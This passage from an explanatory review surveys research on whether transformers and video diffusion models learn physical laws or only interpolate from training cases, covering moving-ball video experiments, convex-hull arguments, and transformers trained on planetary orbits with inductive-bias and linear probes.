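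*Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (Zhai, Grebogi and Lai, 2026) reports the opposite result. One of its test systems is a food chain in which the predators die out if a parameter K exceeds about 0.99976. Transformers trained at K = 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 predicted the fluctuations at those values accurately. At K = 1 they continued to predict fluctuations and never a collapse. Reservoir computers, which keep a random network fixed and train only its output weights, did predict the collapse. Widening the training range did not help the transformers. The two papers used different systems, model sizes and ways of supplying the parameter, and neither shows which of these differences explains the opposite results.

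Alignment may matter for transformers as well. Adding two binary numbers repeats the same operation at every digit, and a looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), ordinary transformers became much less accurate on numbers longer than those in training. The best looped transformers remained accurate on substantially longer numbers, but others with the same design failed on numbers only slightly longer than those in training. The looped design therefore allowed training to find the right procedure but did not ensure that it would.

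### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image or video by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. At each step, a network estimates the score, the direction in which a small change would most increase the probability of the noisy image. The network learns the score from training samples, so its estimates are least reliable where samples are rare.

Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, studied how such a model combines conditions. To generate a room with a couch and a painting, for example, one can try adding the scores for "couch" and "painting" and subtracting the score for an empty room. In a simplified version, the data are points on a plane. The baseline has a variance of 1 in both directions, and each condition raises the variance to 10 in a different direction. The correct combination has a variance of 10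 in both. The point (3, 3) is fairly typical of this combination, but under each single condition it lies three standard deviations out in one direction, where training samples are rare.

The distance between the generated and correct distributions was 0.11 with exact scores and 0.39 with scores learned from 10,000 samples. A correction procedure designed to improve such combinations barely changed the first distance but raised the second to 2.8, because it amplified the errors in the learned scores. In tests on pictures of rooms, the hardest case was generating a couch with a coffee table when the training data rarely showed both. The generated pictures never contained the two together and were badly distorted. Soiffer and colleagues limit their conclusion to standard diffusion models that combine conditions only when generating, and suggest that other architectures or training methods may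 do better.

Diffusion models can produce images unlike any in their training data. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) describes a proof by Kamb and Ganguli that convolutional diffusion models, which process an image through small local windows, can assemble new images from patches of training images. This could explain how a model generates a convincing new scene without any knowledge of motion, since every patch of a frame can look right even when a ball is in the wrong place.

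### Extrapolation in high dimensions

All these results depend on a boundary between inside and outside the data. Yet Balestriero and colleagues showed that almost every new image lies outside the convex hull of the training images. They argue that this can happen even if images vary in only a few ways, because the data may still curve through many dimensions. A single number can specify a point on a curve, but the curve's hull may have hundreds of dimensions, and the hull's dimension determines how many samples are needed for new points to fall inside it.

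Balestriero and colleagues found the same problem with the internal features of a trained image network. When they used 10 of its 512 features, about 90% of test images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, fell inside the hull of the training images. With 30 features, only about 1% did. Since such networks classify new images well, the researchers conclude that whether data falls inside the hull is a poor indicator of how well a model generalises.

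For images, the convex hull of the training data is a misleading guide to whether a new example requires extrapolation. Averaging two frames of a moving ball, for instance, gives two faint balls, not one ball halfway between them. The hull in pixel space consists of such mixtures, so a frame with the ball at a new position between two familiar ones lies outside it, even though the frame is clearly an interpolation in terms of position.

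Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tested this reply on networks that classify digits and small photographs. He compressed the 128 numbers in a network's last hidden layer to 8 or even 4 with little loss of accuracy. In the compressed space, most test images lay inside the hull of the training images, but closeness to training examples predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did. This makes sense, because a point inside the hull can still lie in a large gap in the data.

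We can therefore still distinguish interpolation from extrapolation in terms of the hidden state, although the boundary still depends on how we measure that state. Suppose two training cases have mass 1 and speed 4, and mass 4 and speed 1. A case with mass 2 and speed 2 is not on the straight line between them, since its two numbers add up to 4 instead of 5. If we take logarithms of mass and speed, it is exactly halfway between them. For a single quantity such as fall time, taking logarithms only makes the law easier to extrapolate. It does not move the boundary, because 4 seconds is beyond 2 seconds on either scale.

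The hidden state can also have many dimensions. Twenty-five balls on a flat surface, each with two position and two velocity coordinates, have a state of 100 numbers. Balestriero and colleagues cite a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi, which suggests that if such states were evenly spread, a new one would usually lie outside the hull unless the dataset had about ten trillion examples. But if the balls interact only in pairs, the shared MLP in a graph network needs only the few numbers that describe each pair. A new arrangement of 25 balls may then require no extrapolation, provided that the distances and velocities within each pair are similar to those in the training data.

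## Experiments with balls and collisions in generated video

When OpenAI presented its video generator Sora in February 2024, its report *Video generation models as world simulators* called scaling up models and data "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". Sora could keep track of people who left the frame, and it could show bite marks on a burger after someone had bitten it. OpenAI described such abilities as "purely phenomena of scale", because nobody had built them into the network. It also admitted that Sora got many basic interactions wrong, such as shattering glass.

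Kang and colleagues tested whether a video model can learn laws of motion from video alone. Nobody outside the companies that build large video generators knows exactly which motions are in the training data, so an impressive video might only repeat motions from that data. The researchers therefore trained their own models on simulated clips, which let them choose every speed and size.

### Three laws in a simulator

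The simulator draws two-dimensional scenes of coloured shapes that obey one of three laws. In uniform motion, a ball moves horizontally at constant speed. In an elastic collision, two balls of different sizes and speeds meet head-on and bounce apart without losing energy. In parabolic motion, a ball starts with a horizontal speed and falls under gravity. All balls have the same density, so a ball's size determines its mass.

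For each law, Kang and colleagues trained models on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million clips of 32 frames. In each model, a video encoder compresses the clip, and a diffusion transformer generates a compressed version of the frames after the first three. They had already trained the encoder on ordinary images and videos and then frozen it, but they trained the transformers from scratch. The transformers had between 22 million and 456 million parameters.

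The tests inside the training range used new pairs of radius and speed from the same grid as the training clips. The tests outside it used balls that were smaller or larger than any in training, balls that were slower (below 0.8) or faster (4.5 to 6), and balls that were unfamiliar in both respects. To measure the result, a program found each ball in the generated frames by averaging the positions of its coloured pixels, then computed its velocity from the change in position. The error is the average of

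|v(generated) − v(true)|

over all balls and frames. Even on the simulator's own clips this procedure gives an error of 0.010, so a perfect model would score about 0.010 too.

### Errors inside and outside the training range

Larger models trained on more clips made smaller errors inside the training range. For uniform motion, the error fell from 0.022 for the smallest model with 30,000 clips to an almost perfect 0.012 for a model of 310 million parameters with 3 million clips. Outside the range, the large model's error was 0.427, about 36 times as high. For collisions and falling balls, errors were also at least ten times higher outside the range than inside it.

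More data and larger models did not reliably reduce these errors. For a model with 89.5 million parameters, the error outside the training range was 0.433 with 30,000 clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. The largest model, with 456 million parameters, was no better. If the argument about induction is right, larger models or more clips from the same range could have helped only by shifting training towards a more general rule, and there was no sign of this.

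An error of 0.427 is still probably smaller than exact copying would produce. A model that gave every ball the nearest training speed would be wrong by 0.6 on average for the slow test balls and by 1.25 for the fast ones, but would have no error for balls with a training speed and an unfamiliar size. If the three kinds of test were equally common, its average error would be between 0.6 and 0.7. The real model therefore probably shifted many balls' speeds only part of the way towards a training speed.

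Kang and colleagues checked several other explanations. Clips that they compressed with the frozen encoder and then restored had an error of only 0.0105, so the encoder was not losing the speed. It may still store speed in a form that makes the law hard to extend, as ordinary image features did in Li and colleagues' experiments. Giving the collision models the starting state as numbers, as well as the frames, slightly increased the errors outside the range, and a description in words increased them much more.

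They also took Stable Video Diffusion, an open model pretrained on internet video, and fine-tuned it on the uniform-motion clips. The table compares it with two of the models trained from scratch.

| Source of the clips | Error inside the range | Error outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 89.5 million parameters, from scratch | 0.014 | 0.358 |
| 310 million parameters, from scratch | 0.012 | 0.427 |
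| Stable Video Diffusion, fine-tuned | 0.051 | 0.908 |

Pretraining on real video did not help outside the training range, but the fine-tuned model was also worse inside it. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the large difference between internet videos and plain coloured balls. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a model trained on broad data could do in scenes that resemble its data.

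### Gaps in the training speeds

To test interpolation, the researchers used training sets of 200,000 clips of uniform motion and left out a band of speeds from the middle of the range. When the training speeds ran from 1 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4, balls at speeds in between tended to slow down or speed up towards one of the two groups. With a narrower gap, most balls kept the right speed. Putting some of the missing speeds back, without increasing the number of clips, also restored much of the accuracy.

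The law of inertia is the same however wide the gap is, so a model that applied it would have done equally well with all these training sets. The gradual change from failure to success suggests that the models depended on nearby examples.

In collisions, the models filled gaps much better. If m₁ and m₂ are the masses and v₁ and v₂ the velocities before a head-on elastic collision, the first ball's velocity afterwards is

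v₁′ = [(m₁ − m₂)v₁ + 2m₂v₂] / (m₁ + m₂).

A ball of mass 1 moving right at speed 3 might hit a ball of mass 2 moving left at speed 1. The first ball bounces back at speed 7/3, and the second moves right at 5/3. Kang and colleagues removed one or more squares from the grid of starting velocities. The error inside these holes was about as low as in the training region, even for a very large hole, according to their project page. Errors were large outside the convex hull of the training velocities.

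The hull alone cannot explain both results, because speed 2.5 also lies inside the hull of the uniform-motion data with the missing band. A more likely reason is that a hole in a two-dimensional grid removes only combinations of speeds. Each ball's speed still occurs in training, paired with other speeds of the other ball, whereas no uniform-motion clip shows a speed from the missing band. It also helps that, for given masses, the velocities after a collision are linear in the velocities before it, so smooth interpolation across the hole gives the right answer. Copying the nearest clip would cause errors that grow towards the middle of the hole, so the models seem to have blended several cases in this experiment.

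### Mirrored clips

Another experiment trained models on balls with speeds from 2.5 to 4 and tested them on speeds from 1 to 2.5. One model learned from clips in which every ball moved to the right. In its test videos, the slow balls also moved to the right, but faster than they should have. A second model learned from the same clips and their mirror images, in which the balls moved to the left. In some of its test videos, a slow ball started out to the right and then suddenly reversed.

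The mirrored clips obey the law of inertia just as the originals do, so they should not harm a model that has learned the law. Kang and colleagues suggest that the second model treated a mirrored clip as the closest match for a slow ball. But a ball moving right at speed 1 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5, so the similarity must be looser than a match in velocity. A ball at speed 1 moves less than three pixels over the three opening frames, so its direction is barely visible. The reversals are therefore better evidence that the model had not learned the law than that it looked up the nearest clip.

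### Colour, size, velocity and shape

If a model imitates similar training clips, its output depends on which attributes determine similarity. Kang and colleagues tested this with pairs of attributes, using only two of the four possible combinations in training. For example, the training clips showed red balls and blue squares, and the test clips began with a blue ball or a red square. In all 1,400 test cases, the object kept its colour but changed shape right after the opening frames to match the training clips, so the blue ball became a blue square and the red square became a red ball.

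Trained on small red balls and large blue balls, the model kept the colour and changed the size in all 202 cases where the two conflicted. Tests of other attribute pairs extended this to a ranking of colour, size, velocity and shape, from highest to lowest, with the model keeping the higher-ranked attribute in a conflict. The order stayed the same when the researchers replaced their encoder with that of CogVideo, another open video model.

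They think the ranking reflects how many pixels would have to change. Turning a blue ball red changes nearly every pixel of the ball, while turning it into a square changes only the corners. To test this, they replaced the square with a red ring, whose whole interior differs from a ball's. The model then no longer always kept the colour, and turned the red ring into either a red ball or a blue ring. This supports their explanation, though they did not measure the differences between the compressed clips that the transformer works with.

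These tests used extreme values, such as speeds of exactly 1 and 4. With continuous ranges, the conflict between size and speed almost disappeared, and the model generated most new combinations correctly. Colour and speed still conflicted. After training on slow red balls and fast blue balls, the model made slow blue balls move much too fast. When the researchers repeated the test with only red balls, the speeds were accurate.

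The result for colour and speed is relevant to the idea, from Norton's reply to the grue problem, that other objects could provide evidence about speeds a ball has never had. Each test speed occurred in training on balls of the other colour, but the model failed to transfer it. However, with only two colours, colour was an excellent predictor of speed. A dataset with many colours at many speeds would have made colour useless as a predictor.

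### New combinations of objects

Scale did help with new combinations of objects. Kang and colleagues tested this in PHYRE, a simulator in which balls, bars, jars and sticks fall and collide. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, giving 70 possible sets, or templates. They held back 10 templates for testing and trained on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, with 100,000 clips per template. The objects started at rest, so the model received only the first frame.

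Ten people then judged, on first impression, whether each generated video obeyed the laws of physics. The table gives the share of videos they judged implausible.

| Model | Training templates | Familiar templates | New templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million parameters | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million parameters | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million parameters | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million parameters | 60 | 3% | 24% |

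The researchers conclude that the variety of combinations matters more than the number of clips. The number of clips rose with the number of templates, so the experiment does not fully separate their effects. But the model with 6 templates did very well on familiar templates, which suggests that it had enough clips but too few combinations.

The test also became easier as templates were added to the training set. With 60 of the 70 included, every new template shares three of its four objects with at least seven training templates. And the judges looked for visible violations, so a video could pass even if the objects ended up in the wrong places.

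In a simpler test, half the training clips showed a blue square moving while a red ball stood still, and the other half showed the red ball bouncing off a wall while the square stood still. The model correctly generated both motions at once. But when no training clip showed a red ball bouncing off a wall, the red ball sometimes vanished after a collision. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the model retrieving similar training clips that had no red ball in them.

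Some of the mistakes may have a different cause. Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues (2026), in *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models*, trained diffusion models on five balls that repeatedly hit one another in a box. Models that generate all frames together became less accurate as longer videos brought longer chains of collisions. Their accuracy showed no such decline in equally long videos of a single ball. Balls merged, swapped colours or passed through one another, although the test speeds were familiar.

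Generating the frames in order and adding layers to the network both helped, but adding denoising steps beyond about 50 did not. Diaz Chao and colleagues explain the result for denoising steps with a proof. Because the opening frames allow only one correct future, a network with exact scores could recover it in a single step. Repeating the step therefore adds no ability to work through a longer chain of events, which has to be computed within the network's fixed depth.

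Kang and colleagues' models also generate all frames together, so this weakness could explain some of the broken bars and vanishing balls in the PHYRE videos. It probably doesn't explain most of them, because videos from familiar templates involve similar chains of collisions and only 2% or 3% of those looked wrong. It also can't explain the failures in uniform motion, where nothing collides.

### Do the models imitate cases?

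Kang and colleagues conclude that their models generalise case by case and have not learned universal rules. The claim that these models have not learned universal rules is well supported, since a ball in uniform motion is about the simplest physical system there is and the opening frames contain all the necessary information. The case-by-case claim fits best where training examples are far apart, as in the wide speed gap and the contests between extreme values. Where examples are closer together, the models' behaviour is better described as blending examples than as imitating a single clip.

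In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested the same idea on three open models pretrained on large video collections. They gave each model a picture and a text prompt asking for a certain strength of gravity, bounciness or friction, then measured the value in the generated motion. If a model copied the nearest familiar case, all requests beyond the common range should produce the value at the edge of that range. If it had one default, such as Earth's gravity, the measured values should drift towards that default.

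Neither pattern fitted any of the eight combinations of model and physical quantity that had enough usable clips. In five of the eight, the result depended almost entirely on the random seed, the number that determines the noise from which generation starts. For example, CogVideoX produced a gravity of about 11.4 metres per second squared with one seed and about 7.1 with another, for every requested value from 5 to 15.

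This is evidence against nearest-case imitation as a general account of how video models fail, but it does not contradict the results with moving balls. A written request for weak gravity specifies motion much less precisely than three frames of a moving ball, and a model may fail to connect the words with the movement. Khanbayov and Kurban also had to guess which values were common in the training data. In many cases the models produced no motion that a program could measure, perhaps because the plain test scenes looked unlike ordinary video.

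A wrong video also doesn't show what the network computed while generating it. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) treats the failure to extrapolate as established, but reports that the internal activations of pretrained video models can be used to tell physically possible videos from impossible ones.

### Would broader data be enough?

Kang and colleagues disagree with OpenAI less than it seems, because the two groups mean different things by scaling. In the tests of uniform motion, scaling meant adding more clips from the same narrow range. For a commercial video generator, it usually also means adding more varied clips. Someone who shares OpenAI's optimism could accept all the ball results and still argue that a model trained on enough video will rarely encounter a speed outside its training data. Most new situations would then be interpolations or new combinations,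 and broader data helped with both in the experiments.

Kang and colleagues partly agree and recommend more diverse training data, but they doubt that it can cover everything. In robotics, for example, speeds, joint positions, camera angles, backgrounds and goals all vary at once. The argument for broad data is weaker for rare situations than for common ones.

The gains from scale are very predictable on familiar data. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) reports more than 200 training runs of video models on driving footage. It used the smaller runs to predict the loss of a model with 9 billion parameters on held-out footage, and the prediction was within 3.6% of the result. But the held-out footage shows the same kind of driving, so the loss on it is weak evidence of how well a model handles events that the recordings lack.

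Li and colleagues repeated the ball experiments with the smallest diffusion transformer and a much shorter training run, and measured errors in position instead of velocity. As in the original experiments, the error was much larger outside the training range. For uniform motion at a resolution of 256 by 256 pixels, it was 0.081 inside the range and 0.705 outside it.

They also trained single models on five kinds of motion together, a small step towards broader data. This lowered the average error outside the range from 0.313 to 0.222 at 128 by 128 pixels, but raised it from 0.369 to 0.592 at 256 by 256. Each figure comes from one run, and the joint models trained for longer than some of the separate ones, so the experiment does not show whether a mixture of laws helps. Their coordinate-based model nearly closed the gap at both resolutions, which suggests that the clips contained enough information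 for a learner with a suitable inductive bias.

Models trained on broad data still generate video that violates simple physical laws. *Motion Without State* (2026) tested pretrained video models on scenes in which a ball rolls down from a height and meets a barrier. Unless something pushes it, a ball released from rest cannot roll over a barrier higher than its starting point. The generated balls crossed 43 of the 49 higher barriers that they reached and 65 of the 72 that were low enough to pass, so barrier height made almost no difference. Rolling balls are common in everyday video, so a lack of similar footage is probably not the whole explanation.

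Broad data can also create a problem, because it contains some situations far more often than others. *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (Xiao, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a benchmark of collisions. A model receives a short video that shows how bouncy or heavy the objects are, then predicts a collision from a different starting point. The objects always look the same, so the model can infer these properties only from the video.

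The benchmark compares each prediction with two simulations, one under the rule in the video and one under a rule that was common in training. It also varies how common that rule was, up to 16 times as frequent as the rare one, while keeping the number of rare examples fixed. Xiao and colleagues argue that models trained on such uneven data tend to follow the common rule even when the video supports the rare one. If so, adding ordinary footage could make a model worse at unusual physics, even if all the unusual examples stay in the training data.

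## Experiments with planetary orbits

The ball models of Kang and colleagues made wrong predictions outside their training range. A model can also predict accurately without applying the law that produced its data, as Johannes Kepler's did. In the early seventeenth century, Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. His rules predicted planetary positions very well but did not explain why the orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also covers falling objects and tides.

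In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Keyon Vafa explains that Kepler and Newton both had models that worked well on one task, but only Newton's ideas carried over to new tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used this contrast to test a transformer in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained it to predict the positions of planets, then checked whether it had also learned Newton's law.

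### Two ways to predict an orbit

Suppose a planet of mass m₁ orbits a much heavier star of mass m₂ at a distance r. Newton's law of gravitation says that the star pulls the planet with a force of

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. Dividing by m₁ gives the planet's acceleration, G m₂/r², so the planet's own mass has no effect on its orbit. If x(t) is the planet's position at time step t, a(t) its acceleration towards the star and δ a short time step, the next position is approximately

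x(t+1) = 2x(t) − x(t−1) + δ²a(t).

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the last term bends it towards the star. This method needs only the last two positions and the mass of the star.

Kepler's method fits a curve instead. If θ is the planet's direction as seen from the star, every ellipse with the star at one focus has the form

1/r = A + B cos θ + C sin θ.

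Three past positions are enough to find A, B and C, and more positions help average out errors. The timing follows from another of Kepler's laws, that the line from the star to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. This method uses neither the force nor the star's mass.

Both methods give the same orbit when only the star's gravity acts on a planet. Accurate predictions of such orbits therefore cannot show which method a network uses, just as clips of slow balls could not distinguish the law of inertia from the halving rule.

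### Ten million solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems. Each had up to ten planets and a star 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass. They left out the pull between planets because it is small. For each system, they recorded the positions of the star and planets either every week or every six months.

They then divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins. The axes ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the average distance between the Earth and the Sun), so each bin was about 0.014 AU wide. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the bins of the next position, much as a language model predicts the next word. Its training data contained 20 billion tokens, the units it takes as input and predicts.

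On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. R² measures how much of the variation in the true values the predictions account for, and a perfect model scores 1. Since planets move little in a week, even a crude guess can score well on this measure. However, guessing that a planet stays where it is gave a squared error about 6,000 times as large as the transformer's one step ahead, and about 1,000 times as large 100 steps ahead.

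The new solar systems came from the same distribution as the training data, so these results show interpolation. A network would predict these systems equally well whether it used Kepler's method, Newton's or neither.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe to look beyond the predictions. The probe gives a trained model a small amount of data on a new task and tests how the model generalises from it.

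The probe is easiest to follow in one of their simpler environments, a line with five positions. A piece starts at position 1, and each move is "left", "right" or "stay". The state is the piece's current position. The network first learns to predict the next move from the previous ones, and the probe then has five steps:

1. Give each of the five positions a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the network, meaning train it further, to predict these labels from 100 example sequences of moves.
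3. Record its predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat this with new random labels, always starting from the original network, until there are 100 fine-tuned versions.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of sequences.

The sequences "right, stay" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. A network that bases its predictions on position would give them the same label in every version. "Right, right" ends at position 3, which has its own random label, so the network should give it a different label from the other two in about half the versions.

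Two scores summarise the comparisons. Let φ(x) be the state after sequence x, and let m(x) be a fine-tuned network's prediction for it. Then, with probabilities taken over all versions and pairs of sequences,

R-IB = P(m(x) = m(y), given that φ(x) = φ(y)),

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(y), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(y)).

R-IB, the inductive bias towards respecting state, is high if the network treats equal states alike. D-IB, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, is high if the network treats different states differently.

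For example, suppose four fine-tuned versions predict 1, 0, 1, 1 for "right, stay" and 1, 0, 0, 1 for "right, right, left". The two sequences lead to the same state and the predictions agree in three of four cases, so this pair has an R-IB of 0.75. If the predictions for "right, right" are also 1, 0, 1, 1, they match those for "right, stay" in every case, so that pair has a D-IB of 0.

A network that always outputs 0 would have a perfect R-IB but the worst possible D-IB, so both scores are needed. Vafa and colleagues rescale them so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

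For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and each new task is a random linear function of these numbers. Exact agreement between predictions is too strict a test here, so the researchers measured the average squared difference between the predictions for two orbits. They compared it with the same difference for an oracle, a small model given the true state as input. The transformer matched the oracle poorly. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

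The probe measures transfer to new tasks, so a transformer with a low score might still correctly predict a planet's path at a distance or speed absent from its training data.

### Force predictions

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to predict force. They gave it 1% of the true force vectors for the eight planets of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They had scaled the forces so that each planet's largest was 1, which removed the effect of the masses. This makes the task easy for anyone who applies Newton's law, because the force always points towards the Sun and its strength depends only on the distance.

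An oracle that received the true state did well by predicting each force from the known forces at the two most similar states, a very simple form of case-based generalisation. It did not use Newton's law either. A model could therefore pass the test without using any law if it treated physically similar states as similar, but the fine-tuned transformer did not do even this.

In a larger experiment, the transformer learned to predict the strength of the force from 9,000 simulated one-planet systems. The researchers then used symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions for other systems. They ran the search on five samples, which they call galaxies, of 1,000 predictions each. In the formulas, m₁ is the mass of the planet and m₂ the mass of the star.

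| Sample | Formula that fits the transformer's predictions |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

For the oracle, the same procedure found the correct law, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², in all five samples.

All five formulas describe the same fine-tuned transformer. The simulated planets have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so the formula for Galaxy 2 is practically constant, while the one for Galaxy 3 oscillates wildly. A search for a formula always returns one, even when the numbers follow no simple pattern. The variety of formulas is therefore better evidence that the predictions follow no simple law than for Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the transformer generalises as if it constructed a different law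 for each sample.

The comparison with the oracle is also uneven in this experiment. Force depends on the planet's mass, but the orbit does not, so the transformer cannot infer the mass from the positions. The fine-tuning data therefore included two force values from each test system, whereas the oracle received the mass directly.

An easier version of the experiment used two bodies of similar mass that orbit each other, so both move noticeably. The results were no better, and the resulting force formula was F ∝ m₁/exp(r). Hidden masses are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

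An appendix to the paper reports a small test of three language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at 10 of them, and had to supply the strength at the rest. The prompt called the strengths "outcomes" and did not mention force.

In one orbit, for example, the outcome is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ at a distance of 27.0 from the star. By the inverse-square law, it should be about 11% higher at the last position, where the distance is 25.6. Most of the language models' predictions were poor. But the test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger language models have appeared since. The test also does not show whether the models failed to recognise the outcomes as forces or failed to apply the law.

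### Grouping states by their legal moves

Outside physics, Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to the line with five positions and to the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of pieces on the board. They trained five kinds of network to predict the next move. Four process a sequence step by step with a running memory, and the fifth, a transformer, has direct access to every earlier move. The networks' top predictions were legal moves every time on the line and at least 99% of the time in Othello, but the networks scored much lower on the probe.

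| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The networks scored better on shorter lines, with two or three positions. For Othello, a transformer with random starting weights, fine-tuned on the same small tasks, had an R-IB of 0.71 and a D-IB of 0.84. Compared with this baseline, training on 20 million games left R-IB about the same and lowered D-IB.

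The researchers suspected that the networks group states by which moves are legal next. On the line, positions 2, 3 and 4 allow all three moves, while positions 1 and 5 each allow only two. In Othello, many different boards allow the same set of moves.

To test this, the researchers calculated D-IB separately for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. The transformer scored 0.46 on the first and 0.63 on the second, so it was more likely to confuse boards with the same legal moves. All five networks showed this pattern in both environments. When they fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstruction often had pieces in the wrong places but the same legal moves as the real board.

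The training task may explain this. A network can predict a legal next move without distinguishing two boards that allow the same moves, although the difference may matter later in the game.

Networks with low scores on the probe can still have learned something about the board. The transformer trained on Othello was right 96% of the time when deciding which player had more pieces, compared with 75% for one that started from random weights. Networks with better scores on the probe also tended to do better on tasks like this, though five networks are weak evidence for a general relationship.

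### A transformer that fits ellipses

Kepler's method predicts orbits without computing a force. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a transformer had learned that method rather than one that computes a force. They used a simpler version of the orbit data, with a single time interval, and changed three features of the training.

Liu and colleagues' first change was to replace the bins with coordinates, as both inputs and outputs, and to train on the squared distance between the predicted and true positions, so that the network didn't have to learn the layout of space from the data. A network that predicts bins does have to learn it, because it starts with no information about which bins are neighbours. Bin 3,500 is initially as unrelated to bin 3,501 as to bin 12. With 7,000 bins, the learned layout matched the real one with an R² of only about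 0.86, though fewer bins or more data gave a better match.

Continuous coordinates caused another problem in rollouts. Small errors built up until the planet fell into its star or flew away. The second change was therefore to add random noise to the past positions during training, so that the loss became

Σ |x(t+1) − f(x(t) + σε(t), …, x(0) + σε(0))|²,

where f is the network, ε(t) is random noise and σ sets its strength. The target is still the exact next position. The network therefore learns to make good predictions from slightly wrong inputs, which is what it receives in a rollout.

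Continuous coordinates with a suitable amount of noise gave more accurate rollouts than bins at every training set size. Without noise, they could do worse than bins when the training set was large. This may explain why Vafa and colleagues found that bins worked better.

The transformer's predictions had improved, but it had still not learned Newton's law. The third change was to the context length, the number of past positions that the transformer receives. Liu and colleagues then trained linear probes to estimate the force and properties of the ellipse, such as the lengths of its two axes. A linear probe estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of a network's internal activations and, unlike the inductive bias probe, leaves the network unchanged. The table gives the probes' approximate R² values.

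| Context length | Force | Properties of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Increasing the context length from 2 to 100 gradually made the force harder to read from the network and the ellipse easier. The architecture stayed the same, so a simple inductive bias towards recent positions was enough to move the network from Kepler's quantities towards Newton's.

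The long-context transformer predicted better over long horizons than the short-context one. Fitting a curve to 100 positions averages out errors, while a velocity calculated from two positions carries any error forward. A developer who chose the model with the more accurate rollouts would therefore pick the one that seems to fit ellipses.

The high R² for force is good evidence about how the short-context transformer makes a single prediction, but some of it comes with the task. If we rearrange the formula for the next position, the acceleration is

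a(t) = [x(t+1) − 2x(t) + x(t−1)] / δ².

A network that accurately predicts the next position from the last two must produce this difference in some form. It could do so by working out the ellipse first, so the result was not inevitable. But being able to read the force from the network does not show that the network could use it in a different task, such as those of Vafa and colleagues.

A context of two positions would also not be enough for the original data, because the star's mass varies from system to system. The transformer could not determine from two positions how strongly the star pulls.

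In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that a transformer that fits ellipses is still a valid world model, since several models can explain the same observations equally well. He notes that people can predict the flight of a ball without solving Newton's equations. If developers want a transformer to learn Newton's law, he suggests training it on more varied tasks and limiting some parts of it to the recent past. He advises against a short context for the whole network because some models, such as video models, need a long memory to keep scenes consistent.

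### Damage from fine-tuning

Another reply, *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), questions the use of fine-tuning as a test. The team repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the original size and trained a linear probe to read the force from its activations. On 50 sets of orbits outside the training distribution, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. When the team instead fine-tuned the whole transformer to predict force, as Vafa and colleagues had done, the correlation was only 0.05. A linear probe on the raw positions reached 0.45, so the transformer's processing had made the force much easier to read.

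They argue that fine-tuning overwrote what the transformer had learned. In their copy of the fine-tuning data, every star had the same mass, whereas star masses varied widely in the original training data. Fine-tuning on this data made speed and distance harder to read from the activations. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned transformer's predictions had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true force, so they pointed roughly away from the Sun.

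This explanation fits the predictions for our solar system, where all the planets orbit one star. It fits the larger experiment less well because, according to Vafa and colleagues, the stars in its 9,000 systems vary in mass.

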